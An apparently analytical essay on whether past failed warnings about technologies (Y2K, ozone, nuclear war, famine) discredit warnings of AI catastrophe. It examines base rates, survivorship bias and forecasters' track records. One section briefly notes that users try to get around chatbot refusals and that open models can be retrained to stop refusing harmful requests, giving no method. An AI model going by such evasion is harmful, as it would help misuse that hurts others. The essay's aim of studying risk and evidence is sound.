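A better answer is that latecomers benefited from other people's work. Thomas says that repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996, and that better tools later cut this to a few pennies. Manufacturers corrected products that they sold everywhere, and companies such as British Telecommunications told their foreign counterparts which equipment needed attention. Italy also spent about $97 per telephone line in 1999, by the Center's rough index, against $195 in the United States, so comparing the two countries doesn't show what would have happened without any preparation.

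The defenders' case is weaker at the lower end of the same index, where Bulgaria spent $2 per line while Sweden spent $318. The Center itself wrote that "no significant differences in outcomes are yet apparent" between early and late starters. Quiggin points out that if latecomers could get the same protection for much less money, Australia might have done better to copy Italy.

Small failures probably went unrecorded, since firms had no reason to publicise them. The Senate committee noted that 32 countries officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services reported many there. These gaps make it hard to compare billing errors between countries, but nobody could have hidden a national blackout.

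This evidence supports a narrower version of each side's case. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin accepts in *Y2K* that the repairs were a success for large organisations whose critical systems needed correct dates. The comparison provides little evidence about those systems, because even Italy worked on them. But it is strong evidence against the belief that society would have collapsed without a huge effort to check everything, and it suggests that much of the money was wasted. For most systems, Quiggin recommended "fix on failure", which means repairing faults only after they appear. Krishnan recommends something similar for AI. Fix on failure worked for most small businesses, but not for the pregnant women, because nobody could see that anything had gone wrong.

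In Australia, the official estimate of the Y2K cost was 12 billion Australian dollars, but the government's 17-page account of the programme didn't try to compare costs with benefits. Quiggin thinks the incentives explain a lot. Managers who argued against repairs risked being blamed for any failure, while those who argued for them could always credit a quiet new year to their own caution. According to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, supporters of the programme treated the lack of disruption as evidence that the money had been well spent.

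### Ozone

Nobody could make the same comparison for the ozone layer, because all countries share it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. Chlorine atoms survive the reactions that destroy ozone, so each one destroys thousands of ozone molecules. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring. Two years later researchers flew aircraft into this ozone hole and found less ozone where there was more chlorine monoxide, a product of the reaction between chlorine and ozone. Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and later tightened it until it phased out almost all production of CFCs.

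We can only estimate with models what would have happened without the Montreal Protocol. In 2009 a team led by Paul Newman of NASA simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year. By 2065 that world had lost about two-thirds of the ozone it had in 1980. Production might have grown more slowly, since companies might have found substitutes anyway. But scientists had measured the chemistry in the real atmosphere, and the Antarctic ozone layer has begun to recover as chlorine levels have fallen.

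Y2K forecasters could show that a particular program would fail, but they had no measurements for estimating whether thousands of such failures would make society collapse. Atmospheric scientists, by contrast, could calculate each step from the use of spray cans to the loss of ozone.

The reply that a warning averted the harm succeeds if its proponents can show how the harm would have happened, that people did enough to stop it, and that similar places that did less fared worse. If no such places exist, proponents can use a model instead, provided it has passed tests of its own.

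### Prevention in AI

The pause that the open letter of March 2023 asked for never happened, so it can't have averted any harm. The letter may still have helped by persuading politicians and companies to take the danger seriously, but a signatory who claims this would have to say what they did differently and show that it made a difference.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, ending with the full model in November 2019. If the delay had been preventing a wave of spam and fake news, that wave should have followed once anyone could download the full model, but GPT-2 isn't remembered for one. The delay might have given other people time to prepare, but OpenAI's monitoring had found so little misuse that those people probably had little to prepare for.

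#### Safeguards on released models

The safeguards on today's chatbots are harder to judge. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they watch for users who try to get around the refusals. Anthropic says it has blocked scientists whose work could have supported biological weapons. But blocking a user doesn't show that they would have gone on to cause harm, or that they couldn't get the same help elsewhere.

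Testing the same model with and without its safeguards is the closest AI researchers can come to seeing what would have happened without them. OpenAI, for example, has compared how its models behave with and without the setup its customers get. Such tests can show that a safeguard changes what a model does, but not how many people would have misused the model without it.

One way to test whether safeguards have prevented harm is to compare guarded models with openly released ones. Anyone can download an open model and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, and no company can monitor how people then use it. If people do much more harm with open models than with equally capable guarded ones, the safeguards may be working. But open models are usually less capable than the best guarded models, and that alone may explain a lack of harm from them. Harm is also harder to trace to a model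 that runs on a private computer.

Criminals can also switch models. Suppose 100 fraudsters would have used a guarded model but all switch to an open one because of its refusals. Fraud would then be far more common with the open model than with the guarded one, and it would look as though the safeguards had prevented a lot of fraud when they had only moved it. Researchers would do better to track the total amount of a crime, whichever model is used. When an open model gains an ability that guarded models have had for some time, a jump in the corresponding crime would suggest that the safeguards had been limiting it. If the total barely changes, either the safeguards weren't preventing much or few people wanted to commit that crime.

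Comparing the records of open and closed models could work for fraud or hacking, which happen often enough to count, but we would learn almost nothing about catastrophes from it. Even if open models created a 2% chance of a large biological attack every year, both kinds of model would probably go more than 30 years without being used in one.

#### The training pauses of 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, after another incident, it said it would pause training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

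The companies were responding to a real danger, but a short pause explains very little of the absence of a catastrophe. If training carried a 10% chance of catastrophe per year, spread evenly, two weeks of it would carry a chance of about 0.4%, so those two weeks would very probably have passed without a catastrophe anyway. A pause matters more if the company uses it to make later training safer, but in that case most of the benefit comes from the new safeguards.

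Sceptics likewise can't count a period without harm as evidence that a model was safe if its developer had stopped training it. They also can't count OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra as another harmless release, because the company shelved its planned October release.

Companies that kept training could serve as a rough comparison group. A company that has just had an accident will probably look harder for the next one, so it may report more incidents than a company that never paused, even if its models have become safer. The comparison would be more reliable if all the large developers counted incidents per agent in the same way and let outsiders check the counts. If OpenAI's rate then fell well below that of companies that had neither paused nor added similar safeguards, OpenAI could reasonably claim to have prevented some break-ins. It would still need a separate argument that any of those break-ins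 would have led to a catastrophe.

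## Failed warnings about other technologies as a base rate

Step 5 of the argument from failed warnings is that the new warnings are of the same kind as the old ones. Sceptics who use the broadest version treat every fear of technology as one kind. In effect, they are using a base rate, which is how often something happens in a class of similar cases. An insurer who knows only that a driver is 19 charges what 19-year-olds cost on average. Similarly, someone who can't follow the technical arguments about AI could start from how often earlier warnings about technology came true. That is sensible, but the answer depends on which past cases they count as similar enough (the reference class) and on how they found those cases.

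### The historical case

*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, is one of the strongest statements of this view. It describes alarm about AI as the latest in a series of panics, "all of which have proven to be wrong". One of its examples is a 1964 *New Republic* article that predicted an age of famine, though obesity became widespread instead.

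Mueller has a longer list, mostly of prophecies about war. Just after the Second World War, H.G. Wells wrote that "the end of everything we call life is close at hand". The diplomat Joseph Grew called a future war with the Soviet Union "as certain as anything in this world", and the historian Arnold Toynbee thought it was already clear that wars would keep getting worse. *The Fate of the Earth*, a 1982 bestseller, told readers that they would soon have to choose between abolishing nuclear weapons and ending everything, but people did neither.

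Some of these predictions failed more clearly than others. Grew's can't come true any more, because the Soviet Union no longer exists. Toynbee's prediction and Morgenthau's forecast of a third world war had no date, so they have become less believable but haven't been ruled out.

Mueller's oldest example is a prediction by "the British prime minister" that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, which Mueller connects with chemical weapons. The speaker was Stanley Baldwin, who was a former prime minister when he said it in 1932. The longer extract that Ben Landau-Taylor prints in Palladium shows that Baldwin was talking about aircraft. He thought bombing would destroy Europe unless a younger generation decided to give up air power. Nobody gave it up, and European civilisation survived the war that followed, so the prediction failed even though its condition was met.

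Baldwin was right to expect a catastrophe, and bombers did burn London, Dresden and Tokyo, but he was wrong about its size and mostly wrong about its cause. Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed about 7% of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the 17th century. Probably less than a tenth of the deaths came from new weapons such as tanks and aircraft.

Mueller's explanation for the failed prophecies partly supports his opponents. He points to the stability of the international system, but he also agrees with a *New York Times* editorial that "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to." If restraint is why nobody fought a nuclear war, step 4 is doubtful, because people mostly restrain things they have been warned about.

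Landau-Taylor thinks the fears on his own list of failed apocalypses all spread in much the same way. Intellectuals begin by describing something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and they are usually right about that. Some of them then describe a vivid scenario in which it happens within a decade or two, which requires looser assumptions that the careful ones state. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the scenario without the assumptions. When the apocalypse hasn't arrived after 20 or 30 years, the public loses interest, although nobody has refuted the original argument. He thinks the mistake is always to infer that something will happen soon because it is possible in principle.

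This is a good description of how such fears become popular, and a good reason to be wary of vivid scenarios. But it would count against the AI warnings only if true warnings spread differently. The warning about CFCs and the ozone layer also spread from a few chemists to the newspapers, and it was right. Landau-Taylor doesn't treat the pattern as a refutation either. He wants people to judge each prediction on its technical merits and insist on an argument with no missing steps.

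His list also contains fewer failed warnings than it appears to. Nobody built the cobalt bombs that people feared would make the planet radioactive. Nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, depended on a nuclear war that has not happened. He writes that industry proved able to solve smog, dirty rivers and CFCs, but also that most wealthy countries made companies clean up. His best remaining examples are activists' predictions of worldwide famines in the 1970s and of coastal cities under water by 2015.

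### The coffee comparison

Sceptics also use much less frightening examples, such as coffee. They argue that kings once feared coffee houses, coffee turned out to be fine, and so AI will be fine too. According to the blogger algon33, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has compared fears of AI doom to fears of coffee. Scott Alexander found this kind of argument so bad that he wrote an essay trying to work out what its users could mean.

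He first argues that we learn nothing from one more example of people worrying needlessly, because everyone already knew that this sometimes happens. Taken literally, he thinks, the argument is no better than saying that AI must be a fish because somebody was once wrong to deny that halibut are fish.

Alexander then looks for a better argument behind it. People might mean that most technologies turn out well, but they also cite overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. Or they might mean that doomsday prophecies always fail, since the world is still here. But the people who warned of overpopulation didn't expect everyone to die, and Alexander says plenty of prophecies of mass death have come true.

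The coffee example might instead remind listeners of the many false alarms they already know about, such as the panics over marijuana and violent video games. Alexander answers that listeners could just as well remember tobacco, lead in petrol, the painkiller OxyContin and the tensions before the First World War, which people worried about too little. Turning either list into a rule requires showing that overreacting is more common than underreacting, or the reverse. He thinks nobody has done this and that it may be impossible.

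Finally, he tries treating coffee as one small piece of evidence among many. How strong that evidence is depends on how the speaker found it. Suppose someone argues that Russia will win its war in Ukraine because it has good tanks. If they went looking for Russian advantages, the tanks show only that Russia has at least one advantage. If they picked one aspect of the war at random and Russia was ahead on it, that is slightly stronger evidence. Similarly, coffee would be weak evidence if it came from a fair survey of past fears, and almost no evidence if somebody chose it because the fear was mistaken.

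Alexander admits that his own side argues the same way. Stuart Russell has pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen. Alexander had liked this example as a warning against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible, but he later saw that it has the same form as the coffee argument. It shows only that experts are sometimes wrong to call something impossible, which nobody doubted.

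He is right that hand-picked examples prove little, but some of his counterexamples are weak. He counts the Black Death among the prophecies of mass death that came true, but it is hard to say who predicted it. If people failed to worry about OxyContin, that shows that dangers can go unnoticed, but it isn't evidence about how often warnings are right. Tobacco and lead are better examples, because doctors warned about both long before governments did much.

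algon33 goes further in an essay called *The Doomers Were Right*, which takes the sceptics' favourite examples and argues that the fears came true. Coffee houses did breed revolutions. Books did make people worse at memorising poems, and television and the internet did make them worse at reading difficult works. Machines did put textile workers out of work. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, blames the current alarm partly on "Luddism", but the Luddites were textile workers who broke machines, and they had good reason to fear for their jobs.

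algon33 concedes that these people were only partly right. They said that coffee houses would destroy society, when the better prediction was that coffee houses would produce rebels, and they missed benefits that algon33 thinks outweighed the harm. Some of the claims about causes are also doubtful, since reading habits have changed for many reasons.

Readers of the essay made two good objections. One wrote that picking cases where the pessimists were right is as poor a method as picking cases where they were wrong. Only an unbiased collection of cases could test the sceptics' belief that people overestimate the danger of new things. Another reader pointed out that most of the examples are about moral and social decline rather than everyone dying. A forecast that coffee houses will stir up rebels has more in common with the forecast that AI will take office jobs than with Coxon's warning.

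### Choosing the reference class

Even people who agreed on a fair way of finding cases would disagree about which ones resemble AI. They could count all fears of new technology, or only warnings from the people building it, or only warnings of mass death, or only warnings of extinction. The table sorts five familiar fears into these classes. One is the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that started up in 2008, would create a black hole or another exotic object that would destroy the Earth.

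| Fear | About a new technology? | From the people building it? | Of mass death? | Of extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains | Yes; crashes happened | No | No | No |
| Electricity | Yes; fires and electrocutions happened | No | No | No |
| Large Hadron Collider | Yes; nothing happened | No; its physicists called it safe | Yes; nothing happened | Yes; nothing happened |
| Overpopulation | Doubtful | No | Yes; the predicted famines did not happen | No |
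| Bombing, between the wars | Yes; bombers destroyed cities | Baldwin said some senior airmen regretted flight | Yes; partly fulfilled | Rarely; most people feared the end of civilisation |

Five cases that people happen to keep mentioning can't provide a real base rate, but they show how much the choice of reference class matters. Some of the feared harm happened in three of the four cases involving new technologies, a class that leaves out overpopulation. It happened in one of the three cases where people warned of mass death, and it didn't happen in the only case where they warned of extinction.

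The rate also depends on which fears are counted. Warnings about trains and electricity count as having come true only because the table includes ordinary fears such as crashes and fires. If only fears of the end of the world count, as Guo meant, there are no warnings about either technology to score.

None of the five clearly belongs to the class of warnings by a technology's builders, though many of the best-known AI warnings do. Warnings about nuclear weapons belong there too, since scientists from the Manhattan Project, which made the first atomic bombs, helped found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the journal behind the Doomsday Clock. Their bombs killed more than 100,000 people in 1945, but the nuclear war they later warned about hasn't happened, though it still could. Molecular biologists also warned about their own field. In 1974 some of them asked colleagues to stop certain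 experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the disasters they worried about haven't happened. This class is also too small to provide a base rate, and its cases support different conclusions.

Most cases in a broad reference class have little to do with AI, and narrowing the class to better matches leaves too few cases. The base rate may also change over time. Landau-Taylor accepts that technology has become more destructive and that people are surely closer to being able to destroy civilisation than they were in 1918. If he is right, a warning from 1932 had a lower chance of coming true than an equally careful one has today, so the old failures are weaker evidence about new warnings.

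Sceptics can rightly reply that no technology has yet ended civilisation, however anyone draws the classes, so a warning that one will do so should start from a low probability. But the record doesn't show how low. If 20 independent warnings have all failed, the underlying success rate could still be as high as about 14%, since 20 failures in a row would happen about one time in 20 at that rate. If 200 have failed, the corresponding figure is about 1.5%. People have given far more than 20 such warnings, but many of them repeated one another, and a thousand people repeating Ehrlich's forecast should count as one failure.

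### Attempts to count

Researchers have collected warnings about health and the environment more systematically. In a 2013 review for the European Environment Agency, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation. They judged only four to be false alarms. In about a third of the cases the danger was real, and in another third the science was unsettled. In the others, no regulator had acted, critics had looked at only one of several dangers, or removing one risk would have created another. The count first appeared in Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*.

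Hansen and Tickner looked only at cases that somebody had already called false alarms, and never counted warnings in general, so their study can't support the conclusion that only about 5% of warnings are false. Similarly, we can't estimate how often juries get things wrong from appeals alone, because appeal courts see only disputed verdicts.

Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted on the fear and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the danger didn't exist. This excludes some alarms that almost anyone would call false, such as the supposed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer and the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Large studies have contradicted the vaccine claim, but it led some British parents not to vaccinate their children. Regulators never restricted either product,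 so Hansen and Tickner classed both as "unregulated alarms".

They were more generous to some other warnings. They counted acid rain as a real risk because it damaged some sensitive forests, particularly spruce and fir at high altitude in the eastern United States. The same American research programme found that most forest ecosystems were not known to have suffered, so a warning can be greatly exaggerated and still count as real.

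Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with dangers that governments ignored. But most of their examples of ignored dangers come from a series of reports about early warnings that nobody acted on. Comparing those examples with the 88 disputed cases can't show whether false alarms or ignored dangers are more common, because neither set is a sample from a full list of warnings. Hansen and Tickner favour precaution, but they make the same mistake that Alexander objects to.

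One of the four genuine false alarms was a fear of mass death. In January 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. The strain resembled the flu that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, and about 40 million people got the vaccine. The epidemic never came, and the vaccination programme led to some deaths.

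The officials relied partly on a base rate. A new strain of flu had never appeared without causing a major epidemic, and some of them also saw an eleven-year cycle in the epidemics of 1946, 1957 and 1968. The record was perfect, but it covered very few cases. A member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but the head of the Center for Disease Control thought the vaccine would take too long to distribute once people started falling ill.

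Allan Mazur of Syracuse University came closer to measuring a base rate in a book about 31 health warnings. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of the book in *Resources*, he took his cases from Edward Lawless's list of public controversies about technology between 1948 and 1971. Lawless published the list in 1977, when scientists were still arguing about many of the cases, so Mazur couldn't pick examples to suit a conclusion. A generation later, with more evidence, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken.

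That makes 58% of the warnings valid. The cases included real dangers, such as asbestos and the drug thalidomide, and an unfounded scare over weedkiller on cranberries. With only 31 cases, the true rate for warnings like these could plausibly be from about 41% to 74%. Lawless's list also covers only warnings that became public controversies, and many weaker ones probably never did. Even so, the 58% figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that fears of technology are nearly always wrong.

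Mazur also looked for signs that separated true warnings from false ones. According to Resources, warnings were more often right when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from officials or campaigners. They were also more often right when the news wasn't already full of other health scares. The amount and tone of press coverage made no difference, and hyped warnings were as likely to be valid as the rest. This is some evidence against using Landau-Taylor's pattern of spread to identify false warnings, at least for health.

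These signs are little help in judging warnings about AI. Many of the warnings come from researchers at leading laboratories, but many also come from campaigners, and the news has been full of AI scares. One of Mazur's own cases is also an exception. The warning about the pesticide DDT reached the public through Rachel Carson, who was writing as a journalist and a citizen, soon after other chemical scares.

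Nobody seems to have made a similar list of warnings that technology would kill millions of people or destroy civilisation. Mueller and Landau-Taylor have collected failed warnings, and their opponents have collected successful ones. A useful list would include every warning of mass death found in sources from before the outcome was known, such as newspapers and parliamentary debates. It would record any date or condition attached to each warning and count repeated warnings only once. Until someone makes such a list, any precise base rate for these warnings is a guess.

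### Warnings that nobody could record as fulfilled

Even a perfect list of warnings could never include an extinction warning that came true, however sound such warnings were, because nobody would be left to add it.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) describes a similar problem with natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Scientists estimate how often these happen partly from traces on Earth. But a disaster that had wiped out humanity's ancestors would have left no scientists to find its traces, so the most lethal events will be missing from the record.

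Their simplest model has two numbers. P is the chance that a disaster happens in some period, and Q is the chance that humanity survives it. Among people who are alive afterwards, the share with such a disaster in their past is:

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose P is 50% and Q is 10%, and imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. The disaster strikes 500 of them and leaves survivors on 50. People are alive on 550 planets, and only 50 of those, about 9%, have the disaster in their history. If people on those 550 planets took 9% as the chance of such a disaster, they would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error grows as the disaster becomes more lethal. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that for something certain to kill everyone, the historical record should give us no confidence.

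The Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that some histories are unobservable, but denies that this biases our estimates the way survivorship does. An earlier essay, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also argues against such a bias, though its author was "extremely uncertain".

An example shows how they could be right. Suppose that on 1,000 planets the warnings of extinction are sound, and the chance of extinction in the next century is 50%. On another 1,000 planets the warnings are baseless and the chance is zero. Nobody knows which sort of planet they live on, so everyone starts with 50% credence that the warnings are sound. After a century, people survive on 500 of the dangerous planets and all 1,000 of the safe ones. Only a third of the inhabited planets are dangerous, so the survivors should lower their credence to 33%. If the warnings had instead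 been about a large fire that would kill nobody, people who saw no fire should have lowered their credence to the same figure.

On this reasoning, survival is evidence of safety, even though nobody could have observed the alternative. A patient who wakes up after an operation has learned something about how dangerous it was, although a dead patient couldn't have learned the opposite. One objection is that anyone able to ask the question was bound to find themselves alive, so they learn nothing from being alive. Philosophers haven't settled whether people may treat their own existence as evidence. Doing so seems more natural here, so extinction warnings do lose some credibility as the years pass.

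The dispute affects one of the five familiar fears, that particle accelerators could cause a disaster. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees had argued that accelerators were safe because cosmic rays, particles from space, have been causing more violent collisions for billions of years without destroying anything. Ćirković and colleagues call this argument partly misleading, since nobody would be here if one of those collisions had ended in disaster. For some of the feared disasters, physicists can avoid this problem by looking at distant stars, which cosmic rays also strike. People would still be here to notice if those stars kept disappearing. This evidence is much better than a record of failed warnings because it tests the danger directly.

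None of this is a reason to discount failed warnings of smaller catastrophes. If humanity has a 99% chance of surviving a disaster and P is still 50%, the error in the model is about half of 1%. A ruined Europe, Ehrlich's famines or a repeat of the 1918 flu would have left plenty of people to record that the warnings had come true. A base rate for AI should come mainly from warnings like these, because nobody could ever record an extinction warning coming true.

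## The records and interests of the people who warn

A base rate doesn't depend on who is speaking, but people who can't judge a technical argument often judge the person making it instead. Their version of step 5 is that the new warnings are like the old ones because the same people make them. Those people may have been wrong before, or they may gain something by frightening others. Either is a fair reason to give their word less weight. But a bad forecaster can still make a sound argument, so their record and interests matter less when they offer an argument that others can check.

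### Yudkowsky's record

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom did more than anyone to develop the idea that AI might kill everyone. Yudkowsky has been making forecasts since the 1990s, and by 2022 he thought human extinction was almost certain. That year he wrote that people could hope only to "die with dignity". Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, responded by reviewing Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022).

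Two of those forecasts failed. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom) to arrive "no later than 2010". He thought it could destroy the planet and that people were virtually certain to misuse it, so he wanted somebody to build a superintelligence first. In 2001, he expected his small team's AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, though he called this "only a guess" that depended on funding.

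Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast is probably the closest anyone prominent in the AI debate has come to predicting extinction by a specific date and being wrong. Although it concerned a different technology, Garfinkel finds it informative because it closely resembles Yudkowsky's current views on AI, and because Yudkowsky had already thought hard about the subject and was working with others who took it seriously.

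Garfinkel's third example is Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He imagined a small team with a few deep insights and very little computing power, working in something like a basement. Their AI would rewrite its own code and soon take over the world. Progress since then has needed enormous amounts of computing power and data, which Hanson had accused Yudkowsky of underrating. Garfinkel considers this forecast overconfident but not yet refuted, because a future system could still improve itself suddenly. He also notes that Hanson had praised Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by typing in facts and rules, which now looks like a dead end.

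Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, which he called "extremely high". He asked only that people not defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time.

One reader of the essay gave an example of why the exact number matters. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing extinction by a pandemic makes a difference in only one future out of 10,000, so it is worth one ten-thousandth as much as it otherwise would be. If the chance is 50%, it is worth half as much. People who defer to an overconfident forecaster may therefore neglect other dangers.

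#### Replies to Garfinkel

Some readers objected that Garfinkel had picked his examples to make Yudkowsky look bad. Garfinkel had already called them "cherry-picked" and said that a fuller review would be kinder. He later explained that he had used the first examples that came to mind. He had meant to claim that they were the main beliefs behind each stage of Yudkowsky's career, but dropped the claim when he realised that he couldn't defend it. He also conceded that he had done too little to support his conclusion about deference. A list of examples chosen this way can show that someone makes large mistakes, but not how often they make them.

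Others objected that the two clearest failures date from Yudkowsky's youth and that he has long since disowned his views from then. They compared Garfinkel's use of these failures to digging up somebody's old school essay. Garfinkel doesn't accept the comparison, because very few students decide that a technology is about to kill everyone, start an organisation and spend years on the problem.

A forecast stays on a person's record even if they disown it, though having learned from it would count in their favor. Garfinkel says that Yudkowsky's published regrets are mostly about how long he took to see that AI was dangerous, rather than about his overconfidence. Yudkowsky has since admitted that he was wrong when he was younger, and has pointed out that hardly anyone he knew of in 1999 attached probabilities to forecasts.

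A third critic called a mixed record "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground. On this view, most people with spotless records have never made a bold claim. Garfinkel replied that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true, and may have been first because they were too easily convinced.

The two positions are closer than they sound. The critic also thought Yudkowsky overconfident, but suggested correcting for this and still giving his general outlook a lot of weight. Yudkowsky saw early that advanced AI might be hard to control, which is a good reason to read his arguments, but his record gives little reason to adopt his probability of catastrophe.

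### A forecasting tournament

One person's forecasts are few and easy to cherry-pick. Asking many people the same questions in advance is better, and the Forecasting Research Institute did this in 2022. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters 172 questions about dangers such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. By 2025 the answers to 38 of them were known, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened.

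Four of the questions were about AI's future abilities. Three of these were about scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI achieved.

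| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. This counts against the claim by some sceptics that people in the field always overrate AI. It also weakens the case for dismissing the danger on the basis of superforecasters' general record, since they did worse on AI than that record would suggest. But all four results depended on the same burst of progress, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

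The experts and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts overestimated it by more. The experts expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The climate experts and the AI experts were probably mostly different people, but both expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. So the AI experts may have done better partly because they were optimistic about technology in general, which happened to be right for AI.

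Most individual forecasters also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute says this is partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Anyone who predicts every year that there will be no catastrophe will score extremely well on such questions until there is one. A good short-run record is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that a rare disaster isn't coming.

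#### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The institute had hoped to use participants' accuracy on the short-run questions to judge whose views on extinction to trust. But when it sorted participants into four groups by accuracy, the groups held similar views about the long-term risks. The correlations between accuracy and those views were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

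So neither sceptics nor people who fear extinction can say that the most accurate forecasters in the tournament agreed with them. But this doesn't prove that accuracy doesn't matter. Only 38 questions had answers, and the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was small, so the tournament could easily have missed a real link between accuracy and worry about extinction. None of the 38 questions tested what a superintelligent AI would do to people.

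In another project, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all of them experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The participants then looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. This is more promising than comparing reputations, because each side says in advance which events would count against its view.

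The next large batch of tournament questions also resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Sceptics who said AI had stalled

Sceptics also have track records. Ed Zitron, one of the most widely cited critics of the AI industry, has repeatedly said that the technology was close to its limit. The Hacker News commenter simianwords collected several of his statements, including one from 2024 that he saw "no signs" that transformers, the design behind today's language models, could do significantly more than they already did. Later that year, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering.

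Dan Luu, a programmer who has published several reviews of forecasts, examined Zitron's predictions in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026). In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said the big technology firms were pushing AI into everything because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue then rose from $165 billion in 2024 to $201 billion in 2025, and Google's parent company and Microsoft also grew quickly. Zitron also thought Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that Google's chief executive should lose his job. Gemini had 750 million users by the deadline.

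Zitron's mistake about capability came from his argument in 2024 that models would keep making things up about as often as they did then, and that this limited what they could do. Luu thinks the argument was wrong even at the time, because a programmer could already make a model rewrite its code until the program ran and passed its tests. In January 2026 Zitron still said that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago".

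#### How fair the audit is

Luu is openly contemptuous of Zitron, so his method matters. He asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions without favouring right or wrong ones, read the original posts, and threw out untestable claims. He also left out some that could hardly fail, such as Zitron's claim that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI raised the money, and Luu points out that Zitron's critics are wrong to count this as a failure, but he doesn't count it as a success either. He expects his essay to contain several errors, and he corrected one after a reader pointed out that Zitron had probably meant GPT-4.5, not GPT-5.

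Luu has been at least as hard on optimists. In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, published in 2022, he took his subjects from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists instead of choosing them himself, and found their record poor. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, predicted in 2001 that people would have unlimited lifespans by 2011. Luu found that 7% of the Kurzweil predictions he checked had come true, while Kurzweil's fans often put the figure for the same predictions at 86%.

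Zitron has said he no longer finds it "super useful to attach things to time", and Luu finds fewer dates in Zitron's later predictions. Yudkowsky also declines to give dates. Both may have good reasons, since dates are the hardest part of a forecast. But anyone who complains that Yudkowsky's warnings can't be proven wrong should make the same complaint about Zitron's forecasts of collapse.

### Marcus and Mock

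In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (March 2026), Gary Marcus endorsed the writer Casey Mock's claim that the forecasts of the "doomer community" had been "nearly without exception, wrong" because "the imagined trajectory keeps failing to materialize".

Neither Mock nor Marcus supports this with a failed prediction of catastrophe. In the passage Marcus quotes, Mock doesn't name a forecast. He complains mainly that people who fear AI treat politicians as rational players in a game and can't foresee spite, impulse or bad faith. Marcus objects to a tweet by Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, and to forecasts that AGI would arrive in two to three years. He had rejected those forecasts in the summer of 2025, so their earliest deadline is the summer of 2027. They may well fail, but they hadn't failed when he wrote.

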